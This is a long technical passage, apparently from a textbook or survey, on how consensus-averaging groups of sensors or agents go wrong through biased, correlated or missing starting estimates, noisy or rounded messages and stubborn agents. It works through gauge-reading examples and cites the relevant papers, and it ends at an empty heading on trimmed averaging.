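A group can use good weights and run enough rounds but still agree on a poor answer because its starting estimates were poor. The agents may all be wrong in the same direction, share part of their errors or differ in accuracy, and some may start with no estimate. A designer can calculate how each fault affects the consensus, and each has its own remedy.

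### Shared bias

Suppose agent i's starting estimate is too high by bᵢ on average. The consensus is then too high by

s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ

If every agent has the same bias b, this sum equals b in any network, because the influence weights sum to one. Redistributing influence therefore cannot remove the bias.

Adding agents stops helping much once n passes σ²/b², the point where bias and variance contribute equally to the crowd average's mean squared error. If depth gauge readings scatter by 10 cm and are all biased 2 cm too deep, that point is 25 gauges, where the typical error is 2.8 cm. A thousand gauges would reduce it only to 2.02 cm, so calibrating the gauges would be a better use of money.

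Biases that differ between agents can partly cancel, but the remaining error in the consensus depends on how much influence each agent has. If the hub of the ten-agent star reads 10 cm too deep and the leaves have no bias, the crowd average is 1 cm too deep, but the consensus with equal attention is 3.6 cm too deep.

The agents cannot detect a shared bias themselves, so they need outside information, usually a quantity whose true value the operator knows. The operator can test each gauge at a known depth and correct it. Alternatively, the group can average its readings of the known depth, and the operator can subtract the error of that consensus from later results. The operator has to repeat the test until the random errors average out. If the biases differ, the consensus correction is valid only while the influence weights stay the same.

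### Errors that agents partly share

Gauges from one factory may all read slightly deep on warm days and slightly shallow on cold ones. Over a year they are unbiased, but on any given day their errors tend to have the same sign. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ² and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, where ρ is not negative. Each error then behaves like the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part passes into the consensus in full, like a bias, and only the private parts average out:

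variance of the consensus = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)(s₁² + … + sₙ²)]

With ρ = 0.2, the consensus of ten equally influential agents has a variance of 0.28σ², compared with 0.1σ² if their errors were independent. No crowd, however large, can get the variance below 0.2σ², the level that five independent agents would reach. The table gives the number of independent agents that would be as precise as each equally influential group.

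| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice between two agents, reduces the precision of a group of 1,000 by nine tenths.

Correlation between errors also makes the choice of weights matter less. In the ten-agent star with independent errors, changing from equal attention to Metropolis weights reduces the typical error from 0.42σ to 0.32σ. With ρ = 0.2, the same change reduces it only from 0.58σ to 0.53σ.

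Agents with correlated errors start closer together than independent agents would. The expected variance of their estimates around the group's own mean is (1 − ρ)σ², so as the correlation ρ rises, the group looks more precise even though its average becomes less precise. An operator who knows σ² from earlier tests can check whether the variance is smaller than σ², but one task is not enough. If the errors are normally distributed, the spread of ten readings varies so much by chance that detecting a correlation of 0.2 with any confidence would take more than twenty tasks.

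Adding more agents of the same kind helps little, so it is better to add agents whose errors have different causes. If the shared error comes from the factory, an operator could buy equal numbers of gauges from four factories with unrelated errors. The lower limit on the variance would then fall from 0.2σ² to 0.05σ², which is the variance of the average of twenty independent agents.

### The best weights for agents of unequal accuracy

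When agents differ in accuracy, the crowd average is no longer the best estimate. Suppose the errors are independent and agent i's has variance σᵢ². Moving a small amount of influence δ from agent i to agent j changes the variance of the consensus by about 2δ(sⱼσⱼ² − sᵢσᵢ²). If the two products differ, moving influence towards the agent with the smaller product reduces the variance. At the minimum all the products are therefore equal, so each agent's influence is proportional to its precision:

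sᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²)

The variance of the consensus is then one divided by the sum of the precisions.

Suppose the two outer reservoir gauges have a typical error of 3 metres and the middle one 6 metres. Their precisions are 1/9, 1/36 and 1/9, so the best influence weights are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 4. If the gauges read 12, 24 and 18 metres, the best estimate is (48 + 24 + 72)/9 = 16 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. The crowd average has a typical error of 2.4 metres. Equal attention gives the worst gauge the most influence, and its typical error is 2.8 metres, only slightly better than the 3 metres of one outer gauge alone.

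### Running two averages at once

No gauge can calculate these weights by itself, because the formula contains everyone's precision. But the best estimate is a ratio of two sums, as Olshevsky shows for a sensor network: the sum of precision times estimate, divided by the sum of precision. Agents can find both by local averaging:

1. Each agent calculates its precision, and its precision multiplied by its estimate.
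2. The agents average both numbers with doubly stochastic weights, such as Metropolis weights.
3. Each agent divides its average of the products by its average of the precisions.

Each average is the corresponding sum divided by n, so n cancels. *Optimized Transmission for Parameter Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2019) uses this approach, running average consensus separately on two variables at each node.

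Multiplying the three gauges' precisions by 36 gives 4, 1 and 4 without changing their ratio.

| | Gauge 1: product, precision | Reports | Gauge 2: product, precision | Reports | Gauge 3: product, precision | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48, 4 | 12 | 24, 1 | 24 | 72, 4 | 18 |
| After round 1 | 40, 3 | 13.33 | 48, 3 | 16 | 56, 3 | 18.67 |
| After round 2 | 42.67, 3 | 14.22 | 48, 3 | 16 | 53.33, 3 | 17.78 |
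| In the limit | 48, 3 | 16 | 48, 3 | 16 | 48, 3 | 16 |

An agent that knows n can also work out how accurate the result is. The average precision is 3/36, so the total precision of the three gauges is 1/4 and the variance is 4 square metres.

On one-way links, push-sum can also compute the precision-weighted average without extra messages. Each agent starts its counter at its precision instead of 1, and its value at its precision times its estimate.

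If W is not doubly stochastic, each agent's final weight is proportional to its precision multiplied by its influence weight. With equal attention, the gauges' weights would be in the ratio 8 : 3 : 8, and the group would agree on 16.4 metres. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) studies how signal quality and network position interact in this way, using an extension of the DeGroot model where agents' beliefs include the quality of their information.

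### Agents that adjust their self-weight

A group can also approach the best weights while exchanging only one number per round. Since self-weight adds to an agent's influence, accurate agents should keep more of it and inaccurate ones less. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* works out how much. An agent with influence πᵢ that moves a fraction zᵢ of its weight to its own current estimate ends with influence proportional to πᵢ/(1 − zᵢ). For this to be proportional to 1/σᵢ², the agents need

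1 − zᵢ = απᵢσᵢ²

where α is the same positive number for everyone and is small enough that no zᵢ is negative.

The paper's example has four agents with typical errors of 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.29. Before any adjustment, the third agent is the least accurate but has the most influence, 31 per cent, so the best solution gives it the least self-weight. The second agent gets the most because it starts with very little influence, even though the fourth is more accurate. The adjustment reduces the typical error of the consensus only slightly, from 0.173 to 0.165. The crowd average would already achieve 0.168, since the agents do not differ much in accuracy.

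The paper's main result is that selfish agents find this solution. At each step, a randomly chosen agent picks the self-weight that minimises the variance of its own final estimate, taking the others' choices as fixed. The self-weights converge to an optimal solution with probability one from any starting point. Selfishness does no harm because agents that reach a consensus share the same final estimate, so an agent that reduces its own variance also reduces everyone else's.

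An exception occurs when the two most accurate agents in the group are equally accurate and both ignore everyone else. Neither gains by listening, because it would end up with the other's estimate, which is no better than its own. The random procedure leaves this position because an indifferent agent picks its self-weight at random and so almost certainly starts to listen.

The final self-weights depend on the order in which the agents adjust. Starting from 0.5 each, the four agents finished at 0.67, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.71 in one simulation, while in another the third agent's self-weight fell almost to zero. The influence weights were the same in both simulations. Agents that mostly keep their own estimates need more rounds to agree, which is a reason to prefer lower self-weights.

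Running two averages is usually simpler for someone building a sensor network, because each agent needs to know only its own precision. To choose its best self-weight, an agent would need two totals that depend on every other agent's accuracy, influence and self-weight.

### Where the precisions come from

Both methods assume that agents know their own accuracy. A sensor's maker may supply this figure, but the accuracy of a forecaster or a trained model has to be estimated from cases with known answers. *Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes an early machine-learning version of the idea. Each model's owner tests all the models on the cases in its own data that are most similar to the one being predicted, and gives each model a weight inversely proportional to its mean squared error. The models then average their predictions by DeGroot's rule.

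With enough data, the influence weights approach inverse-error weights. In an artificial test with five models trained on different regions of the data, the new method's squared error was less than one-fiftieth of plain averaging's. On real data sets, plain averaging's squared error was between 0.1 and 96 per cent higher than the new method's, depending on the data and the type of model. Inverse-error weights are optimal only if the models' errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to check in practice.

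### When agents misjudge their own precision

If all agents overstate their precision by the same factor, the factor cancels in the ratio and the estimate is unaffected, but the error calculated for it is too small. If each gauge's typical error is twice the reported value, the typical error of the group's estimate is also twice the calculated value.

A single agent that overstates its precision does much more harm, because the consensus can lose the information in everyone else's estimates. Suppose ten agents all have variance σ², but one reports a typical error of σ/3. Its precision appears nine times as high as anyone else's, so it gets half the influence. The variance of the consensus is then 0.28σ², while the agents calculate it as 0.056σ². If the agent had instead reported a typical error of 3σ, the variance would be only 0.109σ², compared with 0.1σ² for correct weights, because understating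 its precision can at worst lose the information in its own estimate.

An operator can use the same example to decide whether to believe a report of high accuracy:

| | Variance if the group ignores the report | Variance if the group uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The report is true | 0.091σ² | 0.056σ² |
| The report is false | 0.1σ² | 0.278σ² |

The harm from using a false report is exactly five times the benefit from using a true one, so the group should use such reports only if at least five in six are true, and otherwise give everyone equal weight.

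Limiting the reported precisions is a useful compromise. If the highest typical error an agent may report is twice the lowest, the reported precisions differ by at most a factor of four. Even if all the agents are equally accurate and the differences between their reports are meaningless, the group keeps at least 64 per cent of its effective crowd size.

Agents who ignore correlations between errors can also misjudge the precision of a combined estimate. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), naive agents combine their neighbours' reports as if the errors were independent, wrongly regard the result as almost perfect, and therefore learn poorly. *On the Consistency and Confidence of Distributed Dynamic State Estimation* (2015) calls an estimate inconsistent if its stated error is smaller than its real one. When the correlations are unknown, the paper uses covariance intersection,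 a way of combining estimates that remains consistent whatever the correlations are.

For a single number, a simple form of covariance intersection needs only the two averages. The agents keep the same estimate but report its precision as the average of their precisions instead of the sum. For the three gauges, the average is 1/12, which gives a typical error of 3.5 metres. The true typical error is 2 metres if the gauges' errors are independent and at most 3.5 metres however they are correlated, provided each gauge's stated precision is correct. The method is cautious because, when the agents are equally accurate, it treats the group as no more precise than one member.

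### Correlated errors and negative weights

If the operator knows the correlations, the group can do better than inverse-variance weights. Let C be the covariance matrix of the errors, which has the agents' variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The variance of the consensus is sCsᵀ, where sᵀ is the row s written as a column. Moving influence between agents stops helping when every agent's error has the same covariance with the error of the consensus. The best influence weights are therefore proportional to

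C⁻¹1

where 1 is a column of ones. Each agent's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse of C, divided by the total of all the rows. When the errors are independent, this formula reduces to inverse-variance weights.

*Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* gives several examples. In the simplest, three agents each have variance 1, but the first two always make the same error and the third is independent of them. The best weights are ¼, ¼ and ½, so the two identical agents count as one. (Here C has no inverse, but the equal-covariance rule still gives the answer.)

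In another example, two agents' errors have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The first agent's error is then the second's plus uncorrelated noise, so its estimate adds nothing and its best weight is zero. The plain mean has variance 1.25, which is worse than the second agent's estimate alone.

The best weight can even be negative. Suppose agent 1 has variance 2, agent 2 has variance 60, and their covariance is 10. Agent 2's error tends to be about five times agent 1's, so the gap between their estimates shows roughly how far off agent 1 is. If the true value is 10 and agent 1 estimates 11, agent 2 will typically estimate about 15. The best weights are 1.19 and −0.19, which give a combined estimate of 10.24. The variance with these weights is 0.48, compared with 2 for the best non-negative weights, which give agent 2 zero weight, and 20.5 for the plain mean. With two agents, the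 less accurate one gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger.

Negative influence requires negative entries in W, which ordinary local averaging does not allow. The paper gives an example with rows (1.25, −0.25) and (1.56, −0.56). Each row still sums to one, but the estimates can leave the range of the starting values, and with other negative weights they may not converge.

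Negative weights also require accurate covariances. If the two agents' errors were independent, the weights 1.19 and −0.19 would give a variance of 5.0, compared with 1.9 for inverse-variance weights. An operator with only a rough idea of the correlations would do better to keep the weights positive and give less weight to agents that resemble one another.

### When few agents start with an estimate

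In many groups, most agents begin with nothing to report. Only a few sensors may be close enough to a leak to detect it, and only a few villagers may have heard of a new product. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) extends the DeGroot model to such cases. Uninformed agents stay silent. In each round, every agent takes the unweighted mean of the estimates it hears, including its own if it has one, so an uninformed agent that hears only one estimate adopts it.

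For example, in a line of six agents, agent 1 starts with an estimate of 10, agent 4 starts with 20, and the other four have no starting estimate.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | – | – | 20 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| After round 2 | 10 | 13.33 | 16.67 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| In the limit | 16.88 | 16.88 | 16.88 | 16.88 | 16.88 | 16.88 |

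The mean of the two original estimates is 15, but the group agrees on 16.88. Agents 3, 5 and 6 hear agent 4's estimate first, while only agent 2 hears agent 1's first. Each of them copies the estimate it hears first, and the copies count as separate estimates when the averaging begins. If each agent is counted as its own neighbour, agents 1 and 2 have a total degree of 5 and agents 3 to 6 have a total degree of 11, so the influence weights are 5/16 for agent 1's estimate and 11/16 for agent 4's.

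Banerjee and colleagues prove that, on any two-way network, a source's influence is roughly the share of the total degree that belongs to agents closer to it than to any other source. The result is only approximate because agents near the boundary between two sources' groups may start averaging before all their neighbours are informed.

So a network that is wise when everyone starts with a signal can fail when few do. If the line has 100 agents instead of six, with the sources still at positions 1 and 4, agent 4 has 98 per cent of the influence, and the group in effect uses only one of the two signals. If all 100 agents had started with independent estimates, the same line would have an effective crowd size of almost 100.

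This failure can occur even when no agent has many neighbours. Banerjee and colleagues construct a network from a branching tree surrounded by a huge ring, with evenly spaced spokes joining the two. Every agent has two or three neighbours, so the network passes Golub and Jackson's test. But if a few sources are placed at random, nearly all of them are on the ring. The estimate from the source closest to a spoke enters the tree first, then spreads through it and out along all the other spokes before the other estimates have moved far. With a tree 20 layers deep, the spokes are about 3,300 agents apart, but crossing the tree takes only 42 rounds. As the network grows, a single source's influence tends to 1.

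The ring in that example has more than ten billion agents, and more ordinary networks do much better. Banerjee and colleagues prove that in random networks where agents link mainly to others nearby, the expected variance with k randomly placed sources is at most a constant times σ²/k, however large the network.

They also simulated the process on the advice networks of 75 Indian villages, which averaged 216 households. With randomly placed sources, the consensus lost 22.4 per cent of the signals on average, so ten signals were worth about eight. The loss was larger in villages where some sources had much larger territories than others. Neither inequality in the number of neighbours nor the second eigenvalue predicted the loss, so the usual checks on W would miss the problem.

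Placing the sources close together makes the loss worse. On a large ring where the sources form R small, evenly spaced clusters, only the two outermost sources in each cluster reach uninformed agents, so the variance tends to σ²/(2R) however many sources there are. Twenty sources in two clusters therefore carry only as much information as four. In one illustration with eight signals of 0 or 1 and a mean of 0.375, the group agreed on 0.74, and on 0.97 when the clusters were closer together. In the village simulations, 20 sources drawn from three small regions lost 34.4 per cent of the information.

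An organiser who can choose the sources should therefore spread them out. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* also recommends encouraging open and expressive communication between agents.

Programmed agents can avoid the problem completely by running two averages, one of signal times precision and one of precision, and dividing the first by the second. An uninformed agent has a precision of zero, so it starts both numbers at zero. In the line of six, if the two sources have equal precision, the products start at 10, 0, 0, 20, 0 and 0, and the precisions at 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. With doubly stochastic weights, the averages converge to 5 and ⅓, and their ratio is 15, the mean of the two signals. An agent has no estimate until its precision average rises above zero, but it must take part from the first round.

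This requirement is easy to meet with sensors but not with people, who cannot start averaging answers before they know there is a question. Banerjee and colleagues raise this difficulty about a related proposal, in which agents average the share of informed agents alongside their estimates. Multiplying that share by n gives the number of signals. Without it, the agents could not tell whether their consensus rested on 3 signals or 30. Attaching each source's name to its signal would also work, but the lists become unwieldy when there are many sources.

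### What the agents can detect for themselves

Once the agents agree, they all hold the same number, whatever was wrong with their starting estimates. Any evidence of a fault is in those estimates, so each agent should keep a record of its own starting estimate.

With these records, agents can learn something about their accuracy without ever seeing a true value. After each task, an agent squares the difference between its starting estimate and the consensus, and averages the results over many tasks. If the errors are unbiased and independent, this average tends to

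σᵢ²(1 − 2sᵢ) + variance of the consensus

In a large group where nobody has much influence, the average squared distance between an agent's starting estimates and the consensus is close to the agent's own variance. An agent that reports a typical error of 1 metre but usually starts 3 metres from the consensus can therefore discover that it has overstated its precision.

The same check gives the wrong answer if gauges share an error. Suppose that, apart from random errors, nine of ten gauges read 2 metres too deep and the tenth is correct. With equal influence, the consensus is 1.8 metres too deep. The nine faulty gauges are each 0.2 metres from the consensus, and the correct one is 1.8 metres away. If the gauges estimated their precisions from these distances, the only accurate gauge would lose most of its influence.

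| Fault | What agents can find out | What they need from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Bias shared by all | Nothing | A quantity with a known value |
| Correlated errors | Whether starting estimates are unusually close together, over many tasks | Each agent's true variance, or known answers |
| Unequal or misjudged precision | Their typical distance from the consensus, over many tasks | Assurance that errors are not shared |
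| Missing signals | The share of agents that started with a signal | The group's size, to turn the share into a number |

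## Checking the messages and the agents: noise, rounding, stubbornness and faults

A group with sound starting estimates and good weights can still agree on a wrong answer if messages change on the way or some agents do not follow the averaging rule. Averaging spreads these errors through the group, and they can build up from round to round.

### Noise that builds up

Suppose W is doubly stochastic, and every update adds an independent random error with mean zero and variance v to each agent's estimate. The averaging leaves the group's mean unchanged, but the n new errors move it by their own mean, which has variance v/n. No later round reverses this movement. After t rounds, the variance of the group's mean around the true value is

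(σ² + tv)/n

With ten agents and v = 0.01σ², the variance starts at 0.1σ² and doubles to 0.2σ² after a hundred rounds. A larger group would not delay the doubling, because the initial variance and the variance added each round are both divided by n.

The agents cannot detect this drift because they drift together. The noise also pushes them apart, but averaging keeps pulling them back, so their disagreement levels off. *Multi-group connectivity structures and their implications* (2019) calls this "persistent disagreement" and finds in simulated networks that it is smaller when agents have more neighbours. In a ring of ten agents that weight themselves and their two neighbours equally, with the same v, an agent's typical distance from the group's mean settles at about 0.13σ.

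Each agent in this ring does best to stop after 14 rounds, when its error variance has fallen from σ² to about 0.135σ². By round 100, the variance has climbed to 0.22σ². Kar and Moura (2007), in *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks With Imperfect Communication*, describe this as a dilemma between bias and variance, since longer runs bring each sensor closer to the average but add more noise. They give two remedies.

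One is to shrink the weights. If the noise arrives with the messages, an agent that gives its neighbours less weight also lets in less noise. All links use the same weight α(t) in round t, and the weights must satisfy two conditions:

α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + … is infinite

α(1)² + α(2)² + α(3)² + … is finite

The first condition lets the agents move far enough to remove any initial disagreement. The second limits the accumulated noise, because a weight of α multiplies the noise variance by α². The agents then converge to a common value that is random but equals the crowd average in expectation. If every message carries noise of variance m and the network has M two-way links, the variance of this value around the crowd average is 2Mm/n² times the sum of the squared weights.

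The cost is speed. For the three reservoir gauges in a line, with two links, the choice of weights has these effects:

| Weight in round t | Rounds to cut initial disagreement a thousandfold | Noise variance in the group's mean by then | Noise variance if the gauges never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 18 | 0.89m | No limit |
| 1/(3t^0.6) | About 230 | 0.19m | 0.28m |
| 1/(3t) | About 400 million | 0.08m | 0.08m |

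Kar and Moura saw the same trade-off in simulations of 100 sensors with unreliable links. The error fell quickly and then levelled off with weights of 0.33/t, but the error with weights of 0.1/t, which fell more slowly, eventually became smaller. The final variance also depends on the shape of the network. *Network-based consensus averaging with general noisy channels* (2008) derives how it grows with network size for shapes ranging from rings to expanders, which are sparse networks without bottlenecks.

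The other remedy keeps the weights constant, but the agents average for a fixed number of rounds, record the result, return to their starting estimates and repeat. Each agent then takes the mean of its recorded results, so the noise from separate runs partly cancels. In the ring of ten, five runs of 20 rounds give an error variance of about 0.11σ², half that of a single run of 100 rounds. The agents need to coordinate the restarts, and very short runs leave too much disagreement.

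Both remedies work only if the noise averages to zero. In *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) point out that if every agent hears its neighbours' estimates as even slightly higher than they are, the estimates rise without limit. In a ring where agents give two thirds of their weight to messages, an upward error of 1 millimetre per message raises the group's mean by 67 centimetres in a thousand rounds. Shrinking the weights over time only slows the rise, because their sum over all rounds is still infinite.

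### Rounded messages

Digital messages have limited length, so agents often have to round their estimates, which can stop a group from changing long before it agrees. Suppose eleven gauges in a line read 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 20 metres, and each rounds its estimate to the nearest metre after every update. With Metropolis weights, every link has a weight of one third. Each estimate inside the line already equals the average of its neighbours, so it doesn't change. The first estimate moves from 10 to 10.33 and rounds back to 10, and the last moves from 20 to 19.67 and rounds back to 20. The group is stuck with a spread of 10 metres, ten times the rounding step.

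If the gauges store exact estimates and round only their messages, the mean can shift instead. Two gauges that both read 10.9 metres already agree. But if each drops the decimals from its messages and gives half its weight to the message it receives, both estimates move to 10.45, then to about 10.23, and eventually to 10.

El Chamie, Liu and Başar (2014), in *Design and Analysis of Distributed Averaging with Quantized Communication*, analyse a simple correction. Each agent rounds its own estimate as well when it compares itself with its neighbours, and keeps the remainder:

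1. The agent rounds its estimate and sends the rounded value.
2. For each neighbour, it multiplies the difference between the neighbour's rounded value and its own by the weight on their link.
3. It adds these amounts to its exact, unrounded estimate.

The two agents on a link use the same rounded difference, so one gains what the other loses, and the mean stays the same. The two gauges at 10.9 now remain there. The line of eleven gauges also starts to move, because the first gauge stores its 10.33 metres, reaches 10.67 in the next round, and then sends 11 instead of 10.

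The correction works only with suitable weights. Suppose two agents start at 0.5 and 10.5, drop the decimals from their messages and keep only 4 per cent of their weight on themselves. Their rounded values differ by 10, so each moves by 9.6, the first to 10.1 and the second to 0.9. In the next round they move back to 0.5 and 10.5, and the cycle repeats forever. Without rounding, the same weights would halve the disagreement about every eight rounds.

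El Chamie and colleagues prevent such large swings by requiring every agent to keep more than half its weight on its own value. One way to do this is to divide all the Metropolis weights by a number C of at least 2. On any fixed, connected two-way network, after a finite number of rounds, the agents either all send the same rounded value and lie within one rounding step of the crowd average, or they cycle within 2/C steps of it. A larger C narrows the cycle but slows convergence. In simulations with ten agents and starting values between 0 and 100, one run agreed on the rounded value by round 38, while another ended in a cycle that repeated every four rounds.

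An error of up to one rounding step matters little if the step is much smaller than the typical error of the crowd average. If a hundred sensors are each off by 10 cm, their average is off by about 1 cm, so rounding to the nearest millimetre would add little error, but rounding to the nearest 5 cm could make the result much less accurate.

Agents that need more precision can turn rounding error into random noise. If each agent adds a suitable random number before rounding, it might send 10.3 as 10 seven times in ten and as 11 the other three, so the errors average to zero. *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks* (2007), a companion to Kar and Moura's paper, combines randomised rounding with shrinking weights, which can make the mean squared error as small as the designer likes. Agents can also round to a finer grid as their estimates get closer. Makridis and colleagues prove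 that, with suitable settings, their version of this method converges to the exact crowd average on one-way links.

*Randomization and quantization for average consensus* notes that averaging rules in general are not robust to rounding, but the error stays limited under several rounding schemes when the weights are doubly stochastic. Nobody has shown in general that faster rules, such as those that also use estimates from earlier rounds, handle rounding as well.

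### Messages altered in relay

A designer can usually measure the noise in a radio link, but it is much harder to know how people alter a claim when they pass it on. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies a yes-or-no question, such as whether a food is bad for cholesterol. Many independent sources each receive a signal about the answer, and each signal travels to a learner through a separate chain of T noisy steps. At every step, "no" becomes "yes" with probability p, and "yes" becomes "no" with probability q.

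The learner hears a larger share of "yes" messages if the true answer is yes, but the difference is only

(1 − p − q)ᵀ

When p and q are both 10 per cent and the chain has 20 steps, the share is 50.6 per cent if the answer is yes and 49.4 per cent if it is no. A learner who knows p and q exactly can still find the answer by hearing from enough sources, but the number needed grows exponentially with chain length.

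A learner who is slightly unsure of p and q cannot tell whether a small "yes" majority reflects the true answer or a slight tendency to exaggerate. If p is really 10.45 per cent, a true answer of no also produces 50.6 per cent "yes" messages. With more sources, the learner measures this share more precisely but still cannot tell what caused it. Jackson and colleagues prove that if the learner has any continuous uncertainty about the ratio of p to q, then as the chains become longer, its belief returns to what it was before any messages arrived, however fast the number of sources grows.

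The learner in this theorem applies Bayes' rule perfectly, knows the length of every chain and receives each source's signal separately, whereas DeGroot's agents blend the estimates they hear at every step. The theorem therefore does not directly predict what an averaging group will do, but it does show that cleverer receivers cannot always correct for distortion in the messages. The practical remedies are to shorten the chains or to measure the rates of alteration. A learner that can tell how far each message has travelled can estimate the rates itself by comparing messages from different distances.

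### Stubborn agents

An agent that never updates can also spoil the result, even if its messages are accurate. Amir and colleagues call such an agent a bot. It is a closed group of one, so in a connected two-way network everyone else eventually converges to its value.

The pull can be slow, however. Suppose 100 agents all hear one another and weight everyone equally, but one of them never moves. After one round, the other 99 all hold the crowd average. Each later round closes only 1 per cent of their remaining gap to the stubborn agent's estimate, so they take 69 more rounds to cover half the distance. If the group stops after a few rounds, their estimates are still close to the crowd average.

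In the same group, an agent that reports a starting estimate 10 metres too high and then averages normally raises the consensus by 10 centimetres. If it instead sends the same false estimate in every round, it eventually raises everyone's estimate by the full 10 metres.

Two stubborn agents with different values make agreement impossible. If the gauges at the ends of a line of five always report 10 and 20 metres, the three between them settle at 12.5, 15 and 17.5 metres, whatever they first measured. These values contain no information from the middle gauges' own measurements, even though they look like a smooth change in depth along the line.

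Amir and colleagues propose a small change that limits the damage. An agent calculates the average of its neighbours' estimates, but keeps its own estimate if it is within ε of that average. Otherwise, it moves its estimate only until it is ε from the average. (In the version they analyse, the agent compares the average with its own estimate from two rounds earlier.) In a line of agents with ε = 0.1 metres, suppose a bot's estimate is 10 metres too high and the next agents' estimates are too high by 8.1, 6.4, 4.9 metres and so on, reaching zero at the tenth agent. Each agent is within 0.1 metres of its neighbours' average, so none of them moves and the bot's influence stops spreading, whereas it would continue to spread under ordinary averaging.

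They prove that in large networks, if ε is small enough, all but a limited number of agents end close to the true value with high probability. This holds even with a fixed number of bots, and even if agents mishear every message by up to 0.9ε. But the result requires that every agent have a bounded number of neighbours, and that the number of agents within r links grow fairly slowly with r, as in a grid. Many social networks do not meet the second condition, because a few links are enough to reach a large part of the population.

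### Partly stubborn agents

Many agents are neither fully stubborn nor fully open to influence. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, gives agent i a susceptibility aᵢ between zero and one. In each round the agent mixes the usual weighted average with its own starting estimate:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − aᵢ)xᵢ(0)

If every aᵢ is one, this is DeGroot's rule. An agent with aᵢ = 0 never moves.

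To find where the estimates settle, put the susceptibilities on the diagonal of a matrix A that is zero everywhere else. Once nothing changes, the estimates satisfy x = AWx + (I − A)x(0), where I is the identity matrix. Solving for x gives

x(∞) = (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A)x(0)

This limit exists for any starting values if every closed group that contains no smaller closed group has at least one agent with susceptibility below one. In a strongly connected network, one such agent is enough.

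With equal attention and susceptibilities of one half, the three reservoir gauges settle at 15.1, 21.2 and 19.1 metres instead of agreeing on 18.86. The mean of these final values weights the starting estimates by 4/13, 5/13 and 4/13, which is more equal than the DeGroot consensus weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Averaging all three gauges therefore gives a slightly more precise answer than the consensus. Gauge 1 alone is less precise, because its own first reading makes up 72 per cent of its final estimate and its effective crowd size is only about 1.7.

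Tian and colleagues describe these shares as the result of a redistribution in which every agent starts with 1/n. Agent i passes a fraction aᵢ of everything it holds or receives to the agents it listens to, in proportion to its weights, and keeps the rest. An agent that becomes more susceptible therefore loses influence to the agents it listens to, directly or through others.

### Choosing susceptibilities to cancel bias

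Since susceptibilities control influence, a designer can improve a group's answer by setting how stubborn each agent is. Tian and colleagues keep W fixed and choose the susceptibilities so that opposite biases cancel in the mean of the final estimates.

Suppose two gauges weight each other and themselves equally. One reads 1 metre too shallow and the other 3 metres too deep, so in water 17 metres deep they read 16 and 20. Their plain mean is 18. The biases cancel if the first gauge has three quarters of the influence and the second one quarter, because ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 3 = 0. Susceptibilities of 0 and 2/3 produce these shares. The first gauge stays at 16 metres, the second settles at 18, and their mean is 17.

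Neither gauge reports the right depth in that solution, so someone still has to collect both values. Other susceptibilities give the same shares but bring the gauges' final values closer together. With susceptibilities of about 0.93 and 0.98, the gauges settle at 16.93 and 17.07. Convergence is again slower, because the remaining distance to these values takes about 15 rounds to halve, compared with less than one round before.

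In a larger group, the method pairs agents whose biases have opposite signs, calculates the shares that cancel each pair's bias, and combines the pairs. Tian and colleagues prove that suitable susceptibilities exist for every possible set of shares if and only if the network is strongly connected. In one example, five agents have biases of −2, 5, 3, −6 and 1. Susceptibilities of about 0, 0.59, 0.08, 0.54 and 0.64 remove the bias from the group's mean, but setting them all to one half does not.

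All this requires someone to know or learn the proportions of the biases, but not their sizes. Tian and colleagues argue that the sizes may vary from task to task while the proportions stay the same, so subtracting known biases from the readings may not remove the error. If the two gauges are off by −2 and 6 metres on a harder task, subtracting their earlier biases of −1 and 3 leaves errors, but shares of three quarters and one quarter still cancel the biases. The operator can measure the proportions on tasks with known answers, or neighbouring agents can learn them from their record on earlier tasks. If the proportions change, the shares no longer cancel all of the bias.

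The agents can also calculate their own susceptibilities by exchanging messages with neighbours, provided each has at least one neighbour with the opposite bias and knows that neighbour's bias. They cannot do this if everyone listens only to agents with similar errors. If all the biases in the group have the same sign, they cannot cancel, and the group's bias is lowest when the least biased agents have all the influence.

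The method minimises bias first and variance second. For the two gauges, it removes a bias of 1 metre but raises the variance from 0.5σ² to 0.625σ². This lowers the mean squared error only if σ is below about 2.8 metres, so the plain mean is better for noisier gauges.

### Trimmed averaging

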